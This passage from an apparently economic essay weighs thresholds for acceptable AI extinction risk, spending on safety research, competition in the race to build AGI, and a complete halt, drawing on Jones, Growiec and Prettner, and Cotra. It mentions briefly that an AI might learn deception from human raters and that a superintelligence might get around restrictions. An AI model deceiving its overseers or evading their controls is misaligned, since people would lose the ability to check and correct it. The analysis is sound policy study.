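where ρ is the discount rate, g is the growth rate, and C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of the survival minimum. To get 0.28% from this, C₀ has to be about 47,000, and the results for the other two levels of risk aversion imply the same figure. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, according to Jones, so the minimum would be about $1.20 a year. If they consume 100 times the minimum instead, which would put it at $560, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 6.2%. People then have more to gain from growth, because they don't start out so close to the greatest possible well-being.

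The limit also applies to the chance of extinction if AI takes over, which may be much higher than a person's overall P(doom). Suppose a sceptic puts the overall risk at 0.1% because he gives a takeover only a 1% chance. He then believes a takeover would carry a 10% risk of extinction, which is above even the more generous limit.

Finally, the planner in this example gains only faster growth. Jones reports that in his earlier work, relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality, because the people who might die in a catastrophe would otherwise die of something else. Growiec and Prettner reply that AI could also add to other dangers, for example by designing pathogens. Whether AI would save more lives than it endangered depends on what AI can do, not on how averse to risk the planner is.

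### Where a model is still necessary

Thresholds remove the need to agree on P(doom), but most of them rely on an estimate of what a policy would achieve. For safety research, that estimate depends on why AI would be dangerous. If the danger comes from human raters accidentally rewarding deception, as in Cotra's account, better tools for checking an AI's work might remove much of it. If a superintelligence could get around any restriction, spending on stronger restrictions would achieve nothing. Choosing a value for Jones's α therefore means taking a position on much of the dispute about mechanisms.

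Economists also cannot estimate that number from past spending. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Jones's main example calls for spending more than $13,000 a year per American, or trillions of dollars in total. Even if researchers knew what the $50 million had achieved, they could hardly extrapolate from it to spending on that scale.

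The effect of a policy also depends on how companies respond, so a government needs a model of competition as well as one of AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AGI. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can either raise or lower the risk of doom once AGI arrives, depending on the size of the market. A government that limited companies' computing power without knowing which case it was in could accidentally make AGI more dangerous.

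A complete halt is different because, if everybody obeyed it, nobody would build a superintelligence, and there would be no need to know what goals one would have had. It is uncertain whether governments could enforce the halt and what people would lose by it, including any cures that AI would have found. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also about how people would respond, so it needs the same kind of evidence. Compared with a government choosing which safety research to fund, one considering a halt can therefore use a much cruder model of AI, but it must predict much more accurately how other governments would behave.
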